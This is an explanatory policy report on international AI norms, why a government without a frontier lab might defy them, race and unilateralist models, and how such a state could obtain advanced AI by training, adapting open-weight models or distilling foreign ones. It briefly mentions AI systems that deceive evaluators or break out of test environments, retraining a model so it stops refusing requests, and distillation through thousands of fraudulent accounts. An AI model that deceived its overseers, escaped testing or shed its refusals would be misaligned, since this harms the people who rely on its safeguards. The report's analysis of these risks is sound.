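# States that defy international AI norms: how a government outside the leading laboratories could pursue advanced AI, and what others could do

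## What AI development norms exist, and what counts as defecting?

International AI norms are shared expectations about how states should develop and use artificial intelligence. Some are legally binding, some come from declarations that governments sign at summits, and some are only understandings between two leaders. A state defects from a norm when it develops or uses AI in a way the norm prohibits, whether openly, in secret or without ever joining the agreement. A particularly difficult case is a government that pursues advanced AI against the wishes of other states, even though its country has none of the leading AI companies. How much such a government could achieve depends on how quickly capable systems become cheap to build and whether the leading developers stay ahead.

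### Who builds advanced AI, and what it takes

A frontier developer is a company or laboratory that trains the most capable AI systems of its time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all with headquarters in California. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba trail them by months, which makes China a follower. Nearly every other country is an outsider state, meaning that it hosts no frontier developer. The Daily Jagran (2026) describes India, a large outsider state, as one of the world's biggest users of AI, but says that access to powerful models is still a problem there. In 2024 the Indian government committed 103.7 billion rupees (a little over $1 billion) to a national AI programme. This breaks no norm, but it shows that an outsider state can have both the ambition and a budget.

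A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. The developer feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The developer repeats this until the model has processed trillions of words.

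All of that takes compute, the computing power that goes into training or running a model. Engineers count training compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and a rule of thumb gives the total for an ordinary language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and fragments of words in the training data. Each token takes about two operations per parameter for the model to make its prediction and about four more to compute the corrections, which gives the factor of six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Analysts convert stocks of other chips into "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100 chip. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so ten thousand of them would train the model in about 26 days.

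A trained model's weights are a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model on far less hardware than training required. The leading American developers mostly keep their best weights secret and sell access over the internet. Developers of open-weight models publish the file, so anyone can download, run and modify it, and nobody can recall it. Chinese policy favours open release. Xi Jinping urged other countries to adopt open-source AI in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, and he later proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies.

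### Laws, pledges and declarations

The firmest norms are domestic laws, which mostly govern how companies must behave rather than how powerful a system may become. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to a rule about power. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than the example above. Training beyond that threshold is still legal, but the developer must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and guard it against theft. The Act exempts systems that serve only military or national security purposes, which a defiant government might want most.

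In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that China's binding rules, the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, apply when a company offers such a service to the public in mainland China. Regulators can then inspect training data and algorithms, and may require a security assessment before launch. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 lists more alarming possibilities, including models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, but it is only guidance. On Zhao's account, a laboratory that trained a powerful model and offered nothing to the public would seem to fall outside the binding rules.

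The United States relies more on voluntary commitments, scrutiny after release and national security measures such as export controls on advanced chips. These controls are binding American law, and they restrict who may obtain compute far beyond American territory. Because they are unilateral, a foreign government that evades them defies the United States without necessarily breaking any promise of its own.

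Company pledges go further on paper. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Google, China's Zhipu and two from the United Arab Emirates. They promised to define thresholds of intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, and no regulator enforces them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since proposed that independent evaluators work inside the laboratories with ongoing access to training, which American regulation does not require, as Zhao points out. In China, the research group Concordia AI found that only five of ten leading developers had reported safety evaluation results alongside any release over the past year, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety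 deal with China* (2026).

Summit declarations on AI are not legally binding. At Bletchley Park in 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, but committed to little beyond further cooperation. At the 2025 Paris summit, the United States and Britain declined to sign the statement. The Council of Europe did produce a treaty on AI in 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and excludes national defence.

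Norms specific to military AI are no stronger. More than fifty states endorsed a 2023 US declaration on the responsible military use of AI, but China and Russia did not. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons under a United Nations convention in 2014, but ten years of talks produced no treaty.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have discussed the dangers of AI since 2023, with long interruptions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), four people who attended a 2024 meeting in Switzerland recalled that the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic worry and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security advisor, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal for limits as "a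 trap".

Even so, Joe Biden and Xi reached an understanding on nuclear weapons in Peru that November. The Los Angeles Times describes it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Centrum.cz's Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* gives a narrower version, in which humans must make the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is closer to what the White House published at the time. The narrower version would allow far more uses of AI, such as interpreting radar warnings for the officers who advise a president.

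Official contact then lapsed until 2026, when both governments grew alarmed that Anthropic's model Mythos could break into computer systems. Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, and China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

When Xi visited Washington in late September, the White House named the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Its fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), said the two sides would exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. It also announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Elsewhere, superintelligence usually means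 AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and the fact sheet does not imply that such AI exists. Beijing's spokesman Guo Jiakun still called the arrangement an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Both governments confirmed the incident channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

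*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would trigger the channel or what kind of notice would be given. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. He added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold.

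US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent outlined an agenda for later talks that included AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Third governments were not on the reported list. On 10 November he added that the two sides expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether the Dialogue then held a formal session or whether the presidents' conversation counted as the promised exchange.

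That conversation took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Bessent described its most specific result to the broadcaster CNBC the next day, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted from Reuters in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These are very different standards, since the first covers "any" decision and the second only a "major" operation. Centrum.cz adds that it is unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

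VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks contained the military understanding. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", as translated in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's foreign ministry named no limits on military systems. The claim of a military agreement therefore rests on one American official's description. Beijing's published wording is compatible with that description but does not confirm it.

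The two presidents also reportedly agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) attributes the phrase to a Trump interview with NBC and quotes him as adding that "we didn't get into the definition". The wording may not be exact, because the article's quotations from Trump's APEC speech differ noticeably from the transcript other outlets carried, which suggests its quotations may have been translated. There is better evidence for a similar phrase. At a White House briefing on 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not specify what the guardrails would contain, give a date or explain how they would be applied.

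A day earlier he had told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that he said in late September that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies. Perhaps he accepts a bilateral arrangement but rejects a global one, though the September remark fits that reading badly.

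Beijing has not offered to slow down either. Guo wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, and China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, but Xi's programme focuses on spreading the technology. According to The Korea Times, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster warned before the September summit that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's rise.

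None of these laws, pledges or understandings sets an international limit on how capable an AI system may be, and no such limit appears to be in force elsewhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California has proposed the closest thing, a draft agreement that would cap training compute. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Five ways to defect

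Current norms are so limited that states have little to defect from. It still matters to distinguish the types of defection, because each leaves other states with different evidence and grounds for complaint, and a future agreement would have to deal with all of them.

Treaties bind only the governments that consent to them, so a state that never joined a treaty does not violate it by training an AI system the treaty forbids. India, for example, did not violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty by building nuclear weapons, because it had never joined. Other states may still call this defection if the norm is widely held, but their legal argument will be much weaker than their political one.

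Open withdrawal differs because the state once accepted the rule. A treaty normally has an exit clause and a notice period, which give the remaining members time to react. An informal understanding has neither, and a new government can let it lapse without announcement. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks with China but that it showed little interest. The talks faded without either side formally leaving them.

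A state that cheats secretly stays in the agreement while doing the work it forbids. This is worse for the other members than withdrawal, because they keep restraining themselves in the belief that everyone else is doing the same. But a state can only cheat on a rule that is precise enough to break. One example would be a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which an agreement forbids or monitors training. A promise to keep AI "under human control" is hardly precise enough, because almost any government could claim to be honouring it.

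A state that trains no AI itself could still defect by hosting a foreign developer whose own government has forbidden the work, providing it with land, electricity and chips. This kind of defection is unusually easy for an outsider because the host needs no researchers of its own. In a milder version of this, Chinese organisations have already rented computing power in data centres abroad, and the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on the practice three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The host of such a data centre may be frustrating American policy, but it violates no international agreement on AI.

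Finally, a state can break an informal norm, one that governments have stated or simply come to expect. Suppose an army let software choose the targets of a major attack and launch it, while an officer watching a screen had thirty seconds to object. Its government could say that a human had been involved. Without an agreed text, states might still be arguing over whether it had broken the norm after the fighting ended.

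A defector need not be a small or isolated country. The United States and China are the only parties to the Shenzhen understanding, limited as it is, so only they can break it, and both have reasons to. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an adversary does. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless somebody defines which decisions humans must make. In the interview where he announced the understanding, Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Neither government has promised the rest of the world that it will stop at any particular level of capability, so neither can yet accuse an outsider of breaking a limit that it keeps itself.

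## Why would a government press ahead against advice?

An outsider state hears most of its warnings about advanced AI from abroad, often from governments whose own companies are building the technology. The state might ignore these warnings because it fears a rival, because influential people at home want the project, or because its leaders think the danger is small. The best-studied cases of states doing something dangerous over others' objections involve nuclear weapons.

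### Security, domestic politics and prestige

The political scientist Scott Sagan set out three explanations in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996). The most familiar is security. A state with a nuclear-armed rival needs either its own bomb or an ally willing to use one on its behalf, and it can never be sure that the ally would accept the retaliation. On this account, each new arsenal threatens another state, so China armed itself against the United States, India against China, and Pakistan against India. A state may also act before its rival has a bomb. During the Second World War, no government was certain that an atomic bomb was possible, but each knew that the others might be working on one.

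In Sagan's domestic politics model, a state may pursue a weapon because people inside it would gain, whether or not the country would. These people include scientists who want funding, officers who want a mission and politicians who want votes. His main example is India. China tested its first bomb in 1964, and American intelligence had estimated the year before that India could test one in four or five years, but India did not test one until 1974. In the meantime, its officials fought over whether to build a bomb. Homi Bhabha, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, lobbied for one. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri resisted, partly because of the cost, and Bhabha's successor stopped the preparations altogether. When Indira Gandhi approved the 1974 test, she consulted a few personal advisers and nuclear scientists. Her defence minister learned of the decision about ten days before the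 explosion and her foreign minister 48 hours before, which would be odd if security were the main motive. Gandhi was facing a recession, riots and a rail strike, and public support for her rose by a third in the month after the test. Sagan admits that nobody has firm evidence of her reasons.

Prestige is central to Sagan's norms model. Governments of small, poor countries have founded national airlines with no commercial case because they believed a modern state must have one, and Sagan thinks a weapon can serve the same purpose. Prestige can also restrain a state if a widely respected treaty makes abstaining respectable.

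Sagan thinks each model explains some cases well and others badly. He complains that scholars using the security model often start from a decision to build nuclear weapons and work backwards to whatever threat "must" have caused it. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, which compares several countries' histories, defends the security model. In its account, domestic politics and norms matter, but security concerns shape both.

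Writers on AI have mostly borrowed the security model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes work that combines the economics of patent races with the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recommend viewing AI as a whole "through a national security lens". Domestic politics gets less attention, though the MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group behind the draft cap on training compute, expects companies outside such an agreement to lobby their governments against joining, because they would keep the profits of getting close to superintelligence without paying for the damage if it killed everyone. These writers say little about prestige, so it is unclear how much it would matter for AI.

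### How much danger would a government accept?

Suppose a government believes that an AI project has a chance d of ending in catastrophe. If the project goes well, the country gains V, and if it goes badly, the country loses L, with both measured against not starting. A government that weighs outcomes by their probability will proceed if

(1 − d)V > dL, which is the same as d < V / (V + L)

If the government thinks catastrophe would be ten times as bad as success would be good (V = 1, L = 10), it proceeds whenever it puts the probability of catastrophe, d, below 1/11, or about 9%. If it thinks catastrophe would be a hundred times as bad, the limit falls to about 1%.

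Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, including the people who built it. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, they conclude that a government that understood this would have no reason to defect from a treaty and would want to help enforce it. Their example is North Korea, which defied international law to get nuclear weapons but has never used them on its enemies, because its leaders know that nobody wins a nuclear war.

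If d is close to 1, this is right, since no V is worth near-certain death. But governments may understand the argument and still think d is much lower. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a reckless state might try its luck if it believed in a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. With V = 1 and L = 10, a state needn't be reckless to take those odds, because the expected gain is 0.95 and the expected loss is only 0.5. It would refuse only if it thought the catastrophe was more than 19 times as bad as success was good. Extinction surely is that bad for a government that cares about all of its citizens and their descendants, but not every government does.

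A 5% estimate is also in line with expert forecasts. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, puts median forecasts of human extinction from AI at around 5%. It also cites a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, 38% to 51% of whom saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale. A government with a limit of 9% could therefore go ahead if it believed the median forecast, but would stop if it believed the more worried half of the field. Governments already disagree about d, as the 2024 talks in Switzerland suggested.

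North Korea's leaders have not started a nuclear war, but they did build the bomb, because a bomb is useful to its owner even if it never goes off. A state building ever more capable AI would likewise benefit from each step before the last one. But while the consequences of launching a missile are well known, nobody knows in advance which training run would be fatal.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a second answer to the leader who really doesn't see the threat. If the United States, China, Russia and other major powers made clear that they would treat any attempt at superintelligence as a threat to their lives, a doubter would still have the coalition to fear. Threats of sabotage or attack work in the same way, by adding a penalty that the doubter does believe in. This seems the stronger argument, because it only requires enough of the powerful governments to agree about d.

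### What changes when a rival might get there first

The threshold above compares building superintelligence with a world in which nobody builds it. A government may believe that second option isn't available. If it is certain that a rival will otherwise build the same system with the same chance of disaster, d appears on both sides and cancels, so the decision depends only on who wins if things go well.

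Several recent works suggest that a government might press ahead because it fears falling behind a rival. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), states dismantle their safeguards when they see coming second as an infinite loss. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so any country that pauses alone becomes less secure. This formula always favours racing because it leaves out the risk of catastrophe. It describes how a frightened defence ministry might reason, but doesn't show that the ministry would be right.

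A government's decision to press ahead depends a good deal on whether conquest would be as bad for it as an AI catastrophe. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) criticises its own model for treating the two as equal, since states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs. Correcting this can make defection more tempting in that model, at least when the chance of catastrophe is low, because a state that races and loses to a human rival would lose less.

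Most of these models derive from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford paper in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

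Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows how capable anyone is, including themselves. A team that gives up a sliver of safety becomes slightly more likely to win, which is worth more the greater its enmity. It also becomes slightly more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), or at total safety if that number is above 1. More teams and more enmity therefore both mean less safety. With μ = 2, so that the full range of capability counts for twice as much as the full range of precautions, the model's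 formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the last two columns show that knowledge increases the danger. When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader can see how close the runner-up is, and it cuts its precautions to stay ahead if the gap is small. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut precautions in the hope of winning. Extra teams usually add to the danger, but they reduce it if capability matters far more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own, because a weak team that takes risks is less likely to beat all the others. With μ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two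 teams to about 1% with five.

The rightmost column is probably the closest to reality for an outsider state, since its distance from the leaders is well known. In that column, the leader adjusts its safety only to the team directly behind it, so an outsider years behind would put no pressure on anyone until it had nearly caught up. But the model allows only one race and one winner. It also assumes that every team agrees about how dangerous a given level of safety is, so it can't represent the disagreement over d.

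Armstrong and colleagues also assumed that a disaster is no worse than an enemy's victory. Roussel and colleagues drop that assumption in a model of two superpowers that each choose to race or pause. If a racing state wins, it has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, which is C times as bad as winning safely is good. Suppose the states are equally matched, the winner gets everything, and there is little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. The formulas then imply that each state prefers to pause when C is above about 1.6 if the other also pauses, but only when C is above about 8.9 if the other races. Between those values, mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, and which one results depends on whether the states trust each other. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also treat the problem as one of trust, and argue that restraint is in every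 state's interest.

If one side is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both pause, and both put C between about 1.4 and 3.5, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, but the laggard races anyway. Roussel and colleagues call this case "Subversion". It is a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares because one state defects even though both agree completely about the danger. When C is above roughly 4.2, however, no laggard would race against a pausing leader, no matter how far behind it was, and anyone who takes extinction seriously would put C far higher than that.

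Another reason to doubt that a distant outsider would behave like this laggard is that racing is free in the model. A state with a 1% chance of winning could raise it to about 4% by racing while the leader paused, but ordinary costs such as the price of the chips or a round of trade sanctions could easily outweigh so small a gain.

A race also lasts for years, and over that time secrecy looks less attractive than Armstrong and colleagues suggested. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continuously choose their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that, in a two-firm model of the same design, high risk rules out perpetual racing but hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder for the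 firms to maintain. States may differ from firms, but the same reasoning applies to them. Not knowing a rival's progress can calm a race that has no rules, but it undermines an agreement because nobody can tell whether the others are keeping it.

### Twenty governments, one mistake

When any one of many governments can act alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) illustrates this with twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth decides that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and cools the planet anyway.

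The arithmetic is simple. If each of N states independently has a chance p of wrongly judging a harmful project worthwhile, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of twenty states has an independent 5% chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The project will therefore probably happen even though each government is very likely to decide correctly. In this model, all twenty governments want what is best for the world and make only honest errors about what that is. Real governments care less about harm to foreigners, which gives them more reasons to go ahead.

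The 64% depends heavily on the governments judging independently. Governments read the same research and watch the same demonstrations, so their errors will tend to coincide. If all twenty always reached the same verdict, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be just 5%. Or suppose that in one case out of ten, a misleading breakthrough makes the project look attractive and gives each government an even chance of approving it. In the other nine, they all decline. Each government still approves 5% of the time, but the chance that at least one does falls to about 10%. However, about ten of them would then go ahead at once, which would be far harder to stop than a single defector.

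Unequal capacity also lowers the figure, because a state that approves a project it can't carry out does no harm. If only three of the twenty states could build the system, the figure would be 14%. If each of the other seventeen had a 2% chance of succeeding when it tried, the figure would rise only to 16%. Advanced AI today is much closer to this case than to one in which all twenty are equally capable. As capable systems become cheaper to build, the figure moves back towards 64%.

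Bostrom and colleagues propose that a well-meaning actor should treat its own isolation as evidence that it is wrong. If nineteen other governments have considered the same project and declined, a twentieth that wants to proceed is probably mistaken. In one of their examples, an actor deciding alone should go ahead whenever the expected benefit is positive, while each of four actors should go ahead only if the apparent benefit is at least as large as the typical error in its estimate.

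That is good advice among governments that trust one another. A government that suspects the other nineteen of protecting their own advantage learns much less from their disapproval. According to Jake Sullivan, Beijing already sees American proposals that way. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes a broader objection, noting that even Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. Lone dissenters have sometimes been right. But while the world can usually recover when they are wrong, it might not recover from a mistake with superintelligence.

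The same arithmetic makes treaties harder to conclude. If an agreement needs all twenty states to sign and each is 95% likely to do so, the chance that all of them will is only 36%.

### Governments that want useful AI and independence

All of this assumes that a defecting government wants superintelligence, but many outsider states probably do not. A government like India's, which has limited access to powerful models, may only want models that work well, that it can afford, and that no foreign power can switch off. The suspension of foreign access to US models in 2026 made that last wish easier to understand.

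If that is what most outsiders want, other states could offer them much of it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes that members of its agreement share access to their computing clusters for beneficial uses, and that richer members give poorer ones technical help. Such an offer would lower the earlier threshold, because a government would gain something by holding back. Suppose peaceful access were worth 0.6 to a government that valued full success at 1 and catastrophe at −10. It would then go ahead only if it put d below about 4%, compared with 9% if holding back brought it nothing.

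The offer is weak because it provides useful AI without independence. A state that runs its models on somebody else's supervised chips can still lose access, so the offer doesn't address the problem if fear of losing access is why the state wanted its own AI. A government that builds its own chip clusters and trains its own models for ordinary purposes will keep improving them, and it could pass a compute threshold without deciding to pursue superintelligence. Even if it stayed below the threshold, the MIRI team points out, companies and researchers from the member states could move there to escape the rules.

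## How could a state without a frontier laboratory obtain advanced AI?

A government that wants advanced AI needs a trained model and enough chips to run it. It can train the model itself, adapt an open-weight one, distil a foreign one or steal a model's weights. If it lacks chips, it can rent them in another country or invite a foreign company to install them at home. Hardly any country can make the chips, so even the most independent programme depends on a few foreign suppliers.

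### Training a model from scratch

In June 2025, for example, South Korea's government announced a contest to build a model that Korean organisations could train, modify and run without relying on a foreign laboratory. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang et al., 2026) reports that fifteen groups applied and five were chosen that August. The government judges them roughly every six months and gives the losers' resources to the winners.

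For the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 H100 chips from two contestants, SK Telecom and Naver, and shared them among the other three. It spent about $45 million on data, mostly books, news articles and broadcasts from Korean companies, and gave each team about $2 million more to buy its own. It also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage took the money. The government's total budget for the contest is about $350 million.

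With 1,000 H100s for six months, each of the three teams could perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the European Union's threshold but enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. At $3 per chip per hour, the computing would cost about $13 million per team, which many governments could afford. An H100 needs roughly 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, so each team would need only 1.5 megawatts of power.

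All four teams still in the contest released new models in July 2026, and Kan and colleagues conclude that a decent model may be cheaper to train than most people think. They also write that the contest eliminated the best open model made outside China. This is one newsletter's judgement, and the same article describes the contest's budget as tiny compared with what American laboratories spend. The Korean companies also had a head start, since SK Telecom, LG and Naver had all trained language models before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. A country without such companies would probably need much longer than a year.

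Researchers may be harder to find than money. The MIRI Technical Governance Team notes that few people can advance the frontier of AI, so a state could gain a lot if even a handful of them moved there.

A programme on a national scale costs far more than Korea's contest. Erez Askal, who heads Israel's National AI Directorate, wants about 300,000 AI chips, a third of them for universities, government, defence and startups. He estimates that his plan would cost $2 billion to $5 billion a year. The government has committed none of that money, Wrobel reports in *Israel must build own AI infrastructure or risk dependence on foreign tech*. Askal also says Israel needs about two gigawatts of electricity capacity for AI, data centres and chip plants, and has about 1.5.

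### Adapting an open-weight model

Downloading a model that somebody else has trained is much quicker than training one. In July 2026 the Beijing developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which had 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open language model yet. It beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks but trailed both companies' newest flagships, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Open-weight models generally trail the best closed ones by some months, so a state that downloads one starts well ahead of what its own researchers could have built.

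Running such a model takes little hardware by national standards. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights would fill 1.4 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so three servers with eight chips each could hold the weights and leave some memory for running the model. Serving a whole country would take far more. Moonshot had to stop accepting new users within days of the launch because it had run out of computing power.

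The state could adapt the model by training it a little further on its own data, perhaps text in its national language or military documents. For a model with 100 billion parameters and a billion new tokens, the formula for training compute gives 6 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 1/15,000 of the compute used in the original training. The same three servers could do this in about 17 hours, although preparing good data would take weeks or months. The state could also train the model to stop refusing requests, since it controls every weight.

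The United Arab Emirates has used this route. In 2025, an Abu Dhabi university and the technology company G42 released K2 Think, which builds on a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. South Korea, by contrast, removed Naver from its contest for using Qwen components that process images and sound. Naver replied that it had its own versions and could switch to them at any time, but the government would not reinstate it.

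Developers could withhold the next version of a model, which is a reason for Korea's strictness even though no foreign government can recall weights that Koreans have already downloaded. Kan and colleagues imagine a user in 2028 who can't send data to an outside provider and is stuck with a 2027 model because developers have stopped publishing their weights. Licences are also tightening. A company that sells access to AI models and earns more than $20 million a year must negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can offer Kimi K3. A government already defying other states would hardly worry about a licence, but it couldn't make developers keep publishing weights.

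### Distilling a stronger model

In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions, records the answers and trains another model to give similar ones. The developer can also have the strong model grade the other model's answers, then reinforce those that score well. AI companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, but the leading American companies forbid competitors from distilling their models.

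In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of having more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), MiniMax accounted for 13 million of them and redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic later attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Most of this activity involved older or cheaper models. Only one of the distillation cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) involved its most powerful model classes, Fable and Mythos.

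Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, made the same accusation in July, saying that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused six Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and called distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

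Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's improvement to changes in its architecture and denies that it came from distillation. China's commerce ministry called the agencies' claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in Chinese state media). The ministry also said that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models" (quoted in ITPro, *What is AI distillation?*). That claim has some support, since the American company Thinking Machines reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

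Some of the American evidence is weak. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, months before either model existed, so they could have contributed only to later versions. For Kimi K3, people pointed to a screenshot in which the model called itself Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that it did so in a significant share of its answers. This suggests distillation, but the model could also have picked up the habit from the many Claude conversations on the public internet. Researchers interviewed in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said that evidence for distillation was lacking. Anthropic gives more detail because it could trace accounts on its own systems, but it has a commercial interest and supports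 export controls on China.

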